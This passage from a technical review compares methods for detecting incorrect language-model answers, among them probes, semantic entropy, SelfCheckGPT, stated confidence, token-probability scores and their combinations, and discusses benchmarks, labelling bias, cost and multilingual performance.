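Given a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), so it wasn't only recognising hard puzzles. Much of this success came from pairs in which the wrong answer would reach its conclusion sooner, which suggests that the probe picked up signs of hasty reasoning. These signs were visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies did equally well on the same 48 tokens. On school mathematics problems,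 the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, consistent with guessing.

When Kirin used a probe to decide which finished answers to accept, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points with 70% of answers accepted. Choosing among finished answers with a probe worked better than choosing at random, but simple features such as length and token probability worked about as well. With several answers to the same question, using both their agreement and the early probe to decide whether to abstain gave no measurable improvement over using agreement alone.

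## The three families tested on the same outputs

An AUROC depends on the questions, the model and the grading method, so comparing AUROCs from separate studies rarely shows which detector is better. Several groups have therefore tested detectors from all three families on the same answers with the same labels. Supervised probes usually score highest when their training data resemble the test data. Results for sampling methods vary widely between studies, partly because groups implemented them differently and partly because some used poor labels.

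### An early comparison

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of score on eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The scores were trained probes, average token probability, stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when asked about a fact (similar to P(True)) and agreement among ten samples. The test data were true and false statements built from Wikipedia facts, and PopQA questions, which the models answered correctly only 11% to 27% of the time.

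Mahaut and colleagues found that trained probes were the most reliable method. For instruction-tuned models, stated confidence and agreement were workable alternatives. A model's confidence in a fact often changed when the researchers paraphrased or translated it.

The design helped the probes because they were trained on about 54,000 labelled statements or 11,000 labelled questions from the same datasets as the test items. On PopQA, the aim was to predict from the question whether the model would know the answer, so the token-probability score was the average log-probability of the words in the question. An easy question can score poorly because it is oddly worded, so the weak token-probability result on PopQA is poor evidence of how well the perplexity of an answer would have done.

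### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

OpenHalDet, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in June 2026, is much broader. Its main tests use Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Eight of the 17 datasets contain various kinds of questions, and the others cover retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual reading comprehension. Each model answered every item once, and all 16 detectors scored those answers. Detectors that need repeated answers used the same five samples.

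The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors. The first column is one model's average over the eight question sets. The second and third are averages over all four models, one for trivia and one for common misconceptions, calculated from the results for single datasets.

| Detector | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, four models | TruthfulQA, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
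| Self-evaluation, a form of P(True) | 0.716 | 0.821 | 0.586 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.624 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.732 | 0.570 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Supervised probe (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.866 | 0.782 |

SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly the samples contradict each sentence of the original answer, and scores the answer by its most contradicted sentence.

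The probe leads every column, but it was the only one of the six detectors that used labels. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset on 60% of its answers and tested it on another 20%. The first column therefore shows how well a probe performs when labelled answers to the same kind of question are already available. Probes often lose this lead on unfamiliar data.

Even with this help, the probe gained almost nothing on trivia, where SelfCheckGPT came within 0.01 of it without any training. The probe's lead was larger on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. The TruthfulQA test sets are small (154 answers for Llama-3.2-3B), but the difference is too large to be noise. On that model, the 95% interval was 0.68 to 0.82 for the probe and 0.46 to 0.64 for perplexity. It is less clear what the probe learned, because it had trained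 on other TruthfulQA questions and may have picked up which kinds of trick question fool the model.

Stated confidence did better than semantic entropy and self-evaluation on TruthfulQA, though it was the weakest of the six methods on trivia. In a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.73 on TruthfulQA, above perplexity (0.66) and semantic entropy (0.57) but below the probe (0.81). This supports the idea that asking a model how confident it is can expose some errors that it repeats across samples.

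Results on other tasks varied widely. The probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on tool calls, depending on the model. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, no detector reached 0.70 on any of the four main models.

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model raises the best achievable score but doesn't guarantee a better detector. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that add token probabilities and 0.659 for those that use hidden states. Each average combines very different methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two hidden-state methods that don't learn from correctness labels, CCS and EigenScore, averaged 0.57 and 0.62 over all datasets, well below perplexity at 0.73. Three supervised classifiers averaged 0.76 to 0.78. Hidden states helped mainly when detectors were trained on correctness labels, and not always then, since another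 supervised detector scored only 0.61.

The lowest scores in the benchmark are inflated because Li and colleagues used the test data to choose whether high or low scores from each detector indicated an incorrect answer. A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 would therefore count as 0.60. This matters most for small test sets. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, had 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. Under this rule, random guessing on that set would average about 0.59, close to the 0.60 that semantic entropy scored.

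### A probe that outscored the method it imitates

OpenHalDet also includes the semantic entropy probe. This is normally a linear probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, so that there is no need to sample several. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.625 for semantic entropy itself. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy shouldn't outperform it by that much.

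Li and colleagues explain in the appendix on implementation that they fitted a logistic regression to labels of correct and incorrect answers, not to entropy. The probe's name is misleading. It is an ordinary correctness probe, so its score is not evidence that hidden states contain a cleaner version of semantic entropy.

The results on the other models fit this explanation less well. On Qwen3-14B, the semantic entropy probe again came close to SAPLMA (0.729 against 0.740). On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe scored 0.658, close to semantic entropy (0.660) and far below SAPLMA (0.760). The benchmark's overview of methods lists semantic entropy as the probe's training target, but the efficiency measurements, which used Llama-3.2-3B, include a version of the probe that needs five samples per answer. Li and colleagues may have used different versions of the probe for different models.

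### Three ways to ask and a bag of words

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published a preregistered comparison using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual recall and three of mathematics. Agreement among ten samples had the best Brier score. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, but the three methods' calibration errors over all the test questions ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, a difference that could be due to chance.

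The study's clearest result is about wording. The researchers asked each model for its confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns 0

If a model had one underlying level of confidence in each answer, the three formats should rank the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues had set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation, but the number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

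Part of the reason is that the stated confidences hardly varied, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. But this doesn't explain the models' choices to answer or pass. Under that scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they stated 90 or more. Models this small may be bad at following the scoring rule, as Moon found for other small models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

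Ghosh and colleagues also checked how much of a probe's success could come from the wording of the question. They trained linear probes at 21 depths in each model to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its ten answers would vary more than usual. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question and gives rare words more weight.

On factual recall, the probes usually became informative within the first 5% of the layers. In 9 of 11 cases, the bag of words did at least as well as the probe at that depth. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about popular subjects, for example, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.864 and the bag of words 0.882. Many of these questions follow a few templates, such as asking for someone's occupation. Some templates are probably harder than others, so an early-layer probe may be predicting errors from the template.

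Deeper layers contained information that the bag of words missed. The probe on the best layer beat the bag of words in all 11 cases, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81, though picking the best of 21 layers slightly inflates the probe's score. On school mathematics (GSM8K), the bag of words scored 0.50 to 0.63, and probes beat it from the middle layers onward. A probe's AUROC of 0.8 on factual questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's internals without a comparison to the words alone.

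### Why the studies disagree about sampling

Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among samples was the best signal, but semantic entropy was among the worst detectors in OpenHalDet. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect these results.

The Qwen2.5 study compared agreement with weaker alternatives than OpenHalDet used for semantic entropy. Its stated confidence was unstable, its probe learned to predict disagreement rather than errors, and it included no score based on token probabilities. OpenHalDet compared semantic entropy with perplexity and probes trained on correctness. The studies also used different models and measures. Ghosh and colleagues ranked the signals by resolution and Brier score after recalibration, while Li and colleagues used AUROC.

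The choice of score affects detection. In OpenHalDet, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.857 on TriviaQA and semantic entropy averaged 0.732, although both used the same five samples. The samples therefore contained information that semantic entropy did not use. SelfCheckGPT compares them with the answer under test, while semantic entropy scores only the question.

The weights that Li and colleagues used may also have hurt semantic entropy. They weighted each sample by its sequence probability, apparently without correcting for length. Suppose three long answers all mean different things and have log-probabilities of −20, −25 and −30. Their relative weights are then

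$$1 : e^{-5} : e^{-10} \;=\; 1 : 0.0067 : 0.00005$$

The first answer gets 99.3% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.04 nats, as if the model were nearly certain. Weighting the three answers equally gives ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Farquhar and colleagues avoided much of this problem with length-normalised probabilities.

Grouping answers by meaning also works poorly on some tasks. In multiple-choice questions the answer may be a single letter, and "B" and "C" contain little meaning for an entailment model to compare. In mathematics, two correct solutions may take different steps, so neither entails the other. On the two mathematics sets with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above guessing, and SelfCheckGPT had 0.81.

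Another study gives a rough idea of how far such details can move a result. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, also tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, and GPT-4o-mini also supplied their labels:

| Detector, Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA | Li and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues, no examples in prompt | Janiak and colleagues, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
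| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.826 |

The order reverses between the two studies. Janiak and colleagues drew ten samples instead of five, used different prompts, and counted refusals as errors, whereas Li and colleagues left refusals out. It isn't clear which difference matters most. Evidently, methods labelled "semantic entropy" can differ in AUROC by more than 0.1 on the same model and dataset, so the low scores in OpenHalDet are weak evidence against sampling in general.

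### Labels from word overlap

Many studies label answers by how many words they share with the reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that sequence has L words, then

$$P=\frac{L}{\text{words in the answer}},\qquad R=\frac{L}{\text{words in the reference}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers often count an answer as correct if its F₁ is above a threshold such as 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.29, so this correct answer is labelled incorrect. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1999" gets an F₁ of 0.67 and counts as correct.

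Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 answers, a sample chosen to include cases where ROUGE-L and the GPT-4o-mini labels conflicted. The agreement with people was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. On a random sample ROUGE-L would probably look less bad. The researchers then scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. These are average AUROCs over three question sets, without examples in the prompt:

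| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B: word overlap | Language model as judge | Mistral-7B: word overlap | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore measures how spread out the hidden states of the sampled answers are. It outperforms semantic entropy on both models when scored with overlap labels, but not when scored with the better labels, where it does worse on both. Switching to the better labels had the largest effect on perplexity for Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries, lowering its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a drop of 45.9%, but they divided by the lower figure, and the drop is 31% of the original value.

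Bad labels don't always spoil a comparison. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the detector's score from mistakes that go with it. Take the harmless kind first. Suppose a share α of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share β of those labelled incorrect are really right. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, then

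$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 10% of the outputs in each group are mislabeled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66, so the better detector still ranks higher.

Grading errors that correlate with a detector's score can reverse the ranking of detectors. If a grader marked every long answer incorrect and every short one correct, a detector that only counted words would get an AUROC of 1. Word-overlap grading has a weaker form of this bias, because extra words lower precision (P). Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer, so it gets credit for flagging long, correct answers that ROUGE-L has marked incorrect. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC systematically, and more test data won't remove the distortion.

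Santilli and colleagues also tested eight detectors with seven grading methods, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the grading method changed the ranking of the detectors. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with them more than the other grading methods did. These judges can still share a bias with a detector, especially if the same model does both jobs. The researchers recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

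### Answer length as a rival detector

Since length can inflate a detector's score, the length of the answer makes a useful baseline. Janiak and colleagues found that incorrect answers tended to be longer even with labels from GPT-4o-mini, and that simple length scores did surprisingly well. These are average AUROCs with five examples in the prompt:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
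| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Santilli and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Length was competitive with proper detectors when word overlap determined the labels, but ranked last when language models judged the answers. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a baseline can rank last and still be well above chance. In this setting, Janiak and colleagues found that the length of a single answer was the weakest score they compared on Llama, at 0.671, but beat perplexity on Mistral.

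Refusals may account for some of the remaining difference. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as errors, and a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have reliable information about that" is longer than a place name. Length would then partly detect refusals, which a reader can recognize without a detector. Wrong answers may also be longer because, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, a model adds explanation to keep an incorrect claim coherent. In either case, a detector that needs more computation than a word count is worth using only if it clearly performs better.

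### Other languages

Models answer far fewer questions correctly in languages with little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the performance of detectors drops as much. They gave four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters exam questions and factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, having translated the factual questions from English. The detectors were semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and small neural networks trained on the model's activations or attention outputs at the first token of the answer.

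Changing the language from English reduced the models' accuracy much more than it reduced error detection. On questions about capitals, the models averaged 77% correct in English and about 28% in Bengali, while the AUROC of the classifier on activations fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74. On humanities exam questions, the AUROC fell further, from 0.79 to about 0.62 in Bengali. The trained classifiers did better than both sampling methods in every language.

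However, the classifiers needed training data in the language of the test. This table gives the average AUROC on capitals for the classifier trained on attention outputs:

| Training data | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

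A classifier trained only on English performed close to chance in Urdu, even though the questions were the same apart from translation. Training on all five languages together recovered nearly all of the lost performance, much as joint training does for other kinds of distribution shift.

Even when a detector's AUROC is stable across languages, the answers it lets through can be wrong much more often in one language than in another. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in both English and Bengali. With 77% of the English answers and 28% of the Bengali answers correct, about 89% of the English answers it lets through are right, compared with about 48% of the Bengali ones. Datta and colleagues compare relative drops in accuracy and AUROC, which makes detectors look robust but leaves out this effect on users.

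### Cost and access

Li and colleagues measured each detector's average computing time on Llama-3.2-3B across four datasets with fairly short answers. The times exclude generating the original answer and labelling data for the probe.

| Detector | Extra tokens per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| Supervised probe (SAPLMA) | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 10.9 |
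| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 |
| Overlap in wording among five samples | 224 | 435.3 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 224 | 443.8 |

Comparing meanings instead of words added less than nine seconds to the sampling time. Self-evaluation was slow because the model could write out a judgement before giving its verdict. Reading P(True) from the probability of a single token should be much quicker.

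Semantic entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity here, but that ratio overstates the added computation in a real system, which has to generate an answer anyway. Sampling five more answers of similar length brings the total to about six times the computation of answering once. That is still a lot for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before each answer. A probe takes little computation to run, but someone has to collect and grade answers first, and again when the questions change.

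Limited access often rules out some methods before cost becomes a consideration. Vashurin and colleagues observed in 2025 that language model providers often give users only the generated text. Unless they switch to an open-weight model, these users are limited to stated confidence and comparisons among several answers.

In OpenHalDet, a user with access only to a model's text could choose between stated confidence, which was fast but weak, and SelfCheckGPT, which took about 40 times as long and was only sometimes better. Averaged over all the datasets, SelfCheckGPT beat stated confidence by 0.10 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.06 on Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.03 on Qwen3-8B and less than 0.01 on Qwen3-14B. The user could also have an open model read the closed model's answer and probe the open model, since the probes of Obeso and colleagues lost little accuracy on text from other models.

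## Combining the signals

A second detector helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses without flagging too many correct answers. Chauhan reports enough counts to work this out for one case. Llama-3-8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and got 205 wrong. One detector measured agreement among samples and the other was P(True). The counts for the two combined rules follow from how often the detectors disagreed:

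| Flag the answer if | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is low | 142 of 205 (69%) | 58 of 295 (20%) |
| P(True) is low | 147 of 205 (72%) | 64 of 295 (22%) |
| Either is low | 170 of 205 (83%) | 93 of 295 (32%) |
| Both are low | 119 of 205 (58%) | 29 of 295 (10%) |

Adding P(True) to agreement catches 28 more errors but also flags 35 more correct answers. A stricter threshold on one detector would have a similar effect, so these rules for combining signals help little.

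A weighted sum of the scores can do better, depending on how strongly they correlate. Suppose that both scores are normally distributed among correct and incorrect answers, that each separates the two groups by d standard deviations, and that their correlation within each group is ρ. The best weighted sum then separates the groups by

$$d_{\text{both}}=d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}},\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

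Combining two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.80 gives an AUROC of 0.88 if their correlation ρ is 0, 0.83 if it is 0.5, and 0.81 if it is 0.9. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.70, the weaker one adds nothing at a correlation of about 0.62.

### Consistency and token confidence

Chauhan's DECK taxonomy sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether a score from token probabilities is high. The name comes from the initials of its four cells:

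| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: a model names KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib in some samples and KRAS G12D in others, in a sentence whose other tokens are nearly certain. Sampling can catch this. | Entrenched: a model calls an obscure person a politician in every sample, because that is the most common answer to such questions. Neither signal catches this. |
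| Low token confidence | Confabulation: a model gives three different dates for one birthday, each with a low probability. Both signals can catch this. | Knotted: a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time but words it differently, so each wording has a low probability. Token probabilities can catch this. |

The politician is Chauhan's example, and the other three are illustrations. Drift can occur even though the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 1, because many scores average over tokens, which hides doubt about a single token.

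The cells also depend on the thresholds, so they are not fixed kinds of error. Chauhan chose the thresholds that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each dataset. For Llama on TriviaQA, "low" confidence meant any P(True) below 0.996.

Chauhan tested the taxonomy by sorting answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to different kinds of question into its cells. For unanswerable questions, 62–72% of answers were Entrenched. For questions about little-known subjects, Confabulation was the largest cell, with 38–50% of answers, but about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers were Entrenched. For popular subjects, 53–87% were Entrenched. This last result is weak evidence about errors, because the test included correct answers, which are usually consistent and confident too.

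### When all the samples share a meaning

Semantic entropy is zero for both cells on the right of the table. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the answer is incorrect. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and three OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions, usually with ten samples per question. Of the questions answered incorrectly, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

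The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that another model computes from a text, and did not test for entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so this method can group them together. Von Neumann entropy uses the same similarities without forming groups. It is 0 for ten identical answers and ln 10 for ten unrelated ones. On GPT-5.4's summaries it had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.49 for semantic entropy, so those samples differed in ways that the grouping hid. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, it did no better than guessing on the same dataset.

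Token probabilities often still held information when the samples formed one group. Pawar and colleagues' token score, TopK, is

$$U_{\text{TopK}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i+\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i)$$

where H_i is the mean entropy over the most likely tokens (up to five) at each step of sample i, and ℓ̄_i is the mean log-probability of that sample's tokens. On six of the seven datasets, the median TopK score in these single-group cases was higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones. But between 21% and 56% of the incorrect ones, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for correct ones. A useless score would put about half of them there, so TopK ranged from fairly informative to uninformative.

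Token scores can help catch small factual errors that embeddings miss. The correct answer to one finance question was 15 December 2022, but the model gave the year as 2021. Changing one digit hardly alters an embedding, but the probabilities for that digit can still show that the model was uncertain.

Pawar and colleagues tested three ways of combining the signals. CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies the uncertainty u of the answer y* by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

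$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}=u(y^*\mid x)\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-s(y^*,y^{(i)})\bigr]$$

Here s is the similarity between two answers. If every sample is identical to the answer, the second factor is 0 and so is the score, however improbable the tokens were. The product therefore misses an error that the model repeats in every sample, whereas a sum would still reflect the token probabilities.

Their Gated method uses semantic entropy when the samples form several groups and a trained classifier on token features when they form one. Stacked trains a single logistic regression on both kinds of feature. The table averages AUROC over the seven datasets, using one version of each method:

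| Method | Needs labelled answers | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| TopK | No | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| CoCoA, with sequence probability | No | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Gated | Yes | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Stacked | Yes | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The combinations easily beat semantic entropy but add little to the token score. On GPT-5.4, TopK did slightly better than any combination, even though it could use only its variance term because the model's interface returned just one candidate per token.

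Gated may perform worse because it mixes two scales, semantic entropy and the classifier's score. If a question's samples split nine to one, its semantic entropy is 0.33, so Gated ranks it as safer than a question whose samples all agree but whose classifier score is 0.4.

The Stacked methods led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, more than any other family, and the best of them was within 0.05 of the leader in 20. On every dataset, though, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method. It is unclear how much of the Stacked methods' advantage comes from combining signals. None of the 13 methods compared was a classifier trained on token features alone, so the advantage may come from training on labels instead. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the most informative feature was response length.

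### Ensembles and multiple choice

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average, with weights tuned on graded answers. An earlier method, BSDetector, averages two scores: agreement among samples and the model's rating of its own answer (0 for incorrect, 0.5 for uncertain, 1 for correct). Bouchard and Chauhan report that their tuned average usually beat the individual scores it combined. They also report that the ranking of individual scores changed considerably between datasets, which is a good reason to tune the weights on questions like those the system will face. Hybrid Back-Off, the ProbeDrift method, instead changes the weights for each answer according to how unfamiliar it is.

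Chauhan's later tests also include a judge, a language model that grades the answer. On Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.89, and a weighted average of the top three scores had 0.94. For GPT-4o on the same dataset, the AUROC increased from 0.59 to 0.64, so the average was still a weak detector.

The model can also combine the signals itself. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question that includes "None of the above". The probability the model gives an option is its confidence in that answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that showing a model its other samples improves P(True) on short answers.

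Cao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using eight extra samples per question:

| Version | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Every sample as its own option, without grouping | 0.87–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 |
| No extra samples, equivalent to P(True) | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 |

Without grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" become separate options and split the probability between them. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is automatically zero, but this method still makes the model choose between that answer and "None of the above". The score then depends on the model's judgement of a single answer, with no alternatives from the other samples to compare it with.

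### Errors that remain after abstaining

A higher AUROC may not mean fewer errors among the answers a system accepts, which is where errors matter most. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, therefore evaluate the whole policy of answering or abstaining. The system answers only when a risk score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

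Suppose that 60% of a model's answers have a semantic entropy of 0, and 12% of those are wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy must accept all or none of these answers because their scores are tied. Using semantic entropy alone, a user who wants at most 5% errors would have to reject every answer, even if its AUROC is good. A second signal that separates the tied answers can lower the minimum error rate among accepted answers.

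Phillips and colleagues combined each entropy score with a linear probe for correctness, using a logistic regression on the two numbers. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and two sets of medical questions. These are the separate results on TriviaQA:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
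| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near 0. The probe's scores for these answers varied widely, and it often rated the wrong ones as riskier than the right ones.

To check whether a system keeps its promises, Phillips and colleagues set the threshold on held-back answers to meet a target error rate α, then measured the actual rate R(α) on new questions. Target calibration error is the average gap over targets from 5% to 30%:

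$$\mathrm{TCE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\bigr]$$

On biomedical questions with Ministral-8B, entropy scores brought the error rate down to 15% only when the model answered very few questions. When the target error rate was strict, the actual rate was well above it. Adding the probe reduced both problems. Averaged over the four models, combining entropy with the probe improved ranking on all three datasets and calibration to the target in most cases. The main exception was semantic entropy on the harder medical set, where adding the probe did not reliably improve calibration.

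The probe used the hidden state of the prompt, before the model had written an answer. Like semantic entropy, it gives every answer to a question the same score, so the combination can't show which of two answers to the same question is correct. The researchers also fitted the combination on the same data as the probe, which they acknowledge makes its results slightly optimistic.

### Uncertain errors and unreachable answers

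Entropy and probes can be good at different tasks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B 4,000 PopQA questions and allowed them to say "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer and five sampled answers. The researchers called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two samples repeated it and confident if at least four did, provided none of the six answers was correct.

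The entropy of the first answer token separated uncertain from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for a probe on the prompt. The difference was significant for Llama and Gemma, and adding the probe to the entropy brought no clear gain. This is unsurprising, because the two groups are defined by repetition among samples, which is nearly what entropy measures. Sadeghi and Becker had also trained the probe to predict something else, whether any of the six answers would be correct.

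On that second task, the probe beat entropy by 0.09 to 0.37. The task was to identify, among questions where the main answer was wrong or an abstention, those with no correct answer among the six. When the researchers left out abstentions, the probe had an advantage only for Llama and Gemma, and its AUROC was low. One likely reason for the difference is that entropy is low when a model is nearly certain to write "I don't know", even though it has no answer. Abstentions made up 68–92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the probe may largely have learned to predict them.

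The signals complemented each other most clearly on Qwen. Over all its questions, the probe and the entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.877 and 0.879), but combining them raised the AUROC by about 0.07 over entropy alone. By the formula above, combining two normally distributed scores would give this large a gain only if they were almost uncorrelated within each group.

Confident errors were also harder to turn into abstentions. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors and by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

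### Semantic entropy from a single pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid repeated sampling. Training takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Label each question as high or low in entropy, using a threshold.
3. Fit a linear probe that predicts the label from a hidden state.

For a new question, the probe uses only the hidden state that the model computes anyway. This removes the ten extra samples and the grouping step, so detection requires one generation instead of eleven. Unlike a correctness probe, it can also be trained without graded answers, so making training data for a new subject takes only computing time.

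A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will miss errors that the model repeats consistently, just as semantic entropy does. If the question is the capital of Australia, ten answers of "Sydney" get the same "low entropy" label as ten of "Canberra", so a probe that predicted these labels perfectly would rate both as safe. Like other probes, it can also fail on unfamiliar data, so it may miss some wrong answers that vary between samples, which sampling would have caught.

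A different training target may help. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on the confidence from their multiple-choice method, again without correctness labels. On Qwen2.5-32B, its Brier score was about as good as a correctness probe's on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it was clearly better than the scores of both a correctness probe and a semantic entropy probe. But the Brier score measures both ranking and calibration, and the correctness probe may have done worse on unfamiliar data only because its confidence still matched the accuracy on its old dataset, which recalibration could fix.

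### An error that no combination exposes

Suppose that a model gives these answers to two questions (the scores are invented):

| | "Ottawa" (capital of Canada) | "Sydney" (capital of Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that agree | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Probe's estimate that the answer is correct | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Correct | Yes | No |

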